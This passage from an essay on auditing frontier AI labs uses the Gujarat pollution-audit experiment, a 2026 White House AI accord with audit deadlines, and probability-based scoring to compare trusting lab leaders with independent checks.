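An outside audit can check records that the public never sees, but its value depends on the auditor's incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues published an experiment in 2013 that changed this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to those plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These changes made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

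That is strong evidence that independent auditors can find the truth and change behaviour. It is less clear that the result carries over to AI, because a lab's judgement of danger, unlike a smokestack, has no measurable output or legal limit.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI labs. They think current audits reach the lowest level at best. They want the leading companies to reach the next level soon, where auditors see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a careful audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models.

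One proposal for protecting auditors' independence recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, that people wait before moving between the labs and the firms that audit them, and that someone audit the auditors. The proposal doesn't test whether such audits work, and several of its authors belong to organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing. But its advice about payment and independence fits the results from Gujarat.

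### The commitments of December 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX promised outside audits by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees everyone else.

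The accord had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that checks how safe its models are | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
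| Meet its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino.

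Hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, so meeting the December deadline would be weak evidence of reliability. A company would give better evidence if it later published an unfavourable finding or delayed a profitable model because of one. The commitments also let each company hire its own auditor, much as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

The auditors' task is also narrow. They will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An auditor could confirm that every control works without knowing whether the lab's leaders chose the right dangers to guard against.

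Government evaluators could check the auditors' work, but they have problems too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US centre for AI standards, which is part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

The White House task force that oversees the accord has also told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Those reports could supply the near-miss data that outsiders lack, provided the task force punishes labs for concealing incidents rather than for having them.

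### Staged records, missing records and bold leaders

A lab that knows reviewers will read its records can write them to impress. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring emissions on the road, where the company didn't expect tests. Auditors of AI labs should likewise choose which files to read and which employees to interview, and compare the written reasons with computer logs from the same day. If careless labs are as likely as careful ones to produce a certain kind of document, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not affect the result.

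Leaders with good judgement may also leave no written record of it. Experienced firefighters often make excellent decisions that they can't fully explain, and lawyers may advise executives not to write down doubts that could later appear in court. Suppose that 60% of leaders with good judgement leave usable records, compared with 40% of the rest. The absence of records then has a ratio of 40 to 60, or 0.67, which would lower the estimate for Alder's head from 36% to 27%. Leaders can avoid this modest penalty without explaining their intuitions by writing down a probability and a date, which an outside body can keep confidential until the result is known.

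Simply counting failures would penalise bold leaders, but a score based on probabilities need not. A leader who backs ten risky projects and gives each a 20% chance of success should expect eight to fail. If eight do, the leader's Brier score is 0.16. A cautious leader who gives each of ten safe projects an 80% chance gets the same score if eight succeed.

Bold leaders lose points only if they were overconfident, and the same rule should apply to leaders who take bold precautions. Someone who stops a profitable training run because of an ambiguous alert will usually find that nothing was wrong. If they said beforehand that this was likely, they should not lose credit for the false alarm.

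### Arguments and checks instead of trust

A government could judge leaders' arguments instead of the leaders themselves. The quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and critics can test each step. This works best when the evidence is public. If a lab's head says that a new model is safe because of private test results, an official can follow the argument but can't tell whether its premises are true. Specialists also disagree about the largest dangers after hearing the same arguments, so an official who picks the most persuasive one may be rewarding skill in debate.

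On-site checks are more promising. If the head of Alder has a 36% chance of catching a serious danger before release, 64% of such dangers get through. If outside testers then catch 70% of the dangers that the head misses, only 19% get through. To match that by trust alone, the government would need a leader with an 81% chance of catching each danger.

That calculation depends on the testers being independent. If they see only what the lab chooses to show them and catch just 30% of what the head misses, 45% of the dangers still get through. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that transparency is not enough, because outsiders need both access to confidential details and the expertise to interpret them.

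Outside checks still require someone to trust the testers, but testers can build a track record more easily than the head of a lab can. A government could plant 20 known faults in practice systems and count how many each team finds. A team that found 14 would have a 70% success rate on a task close to its real one, and it could repeat the exercise every few months. Real dangers may be harder to find than planted ones, so 70% would probably be too optimistic, but the exercise would still test safety judgement far more directly than a bet on larger models does.
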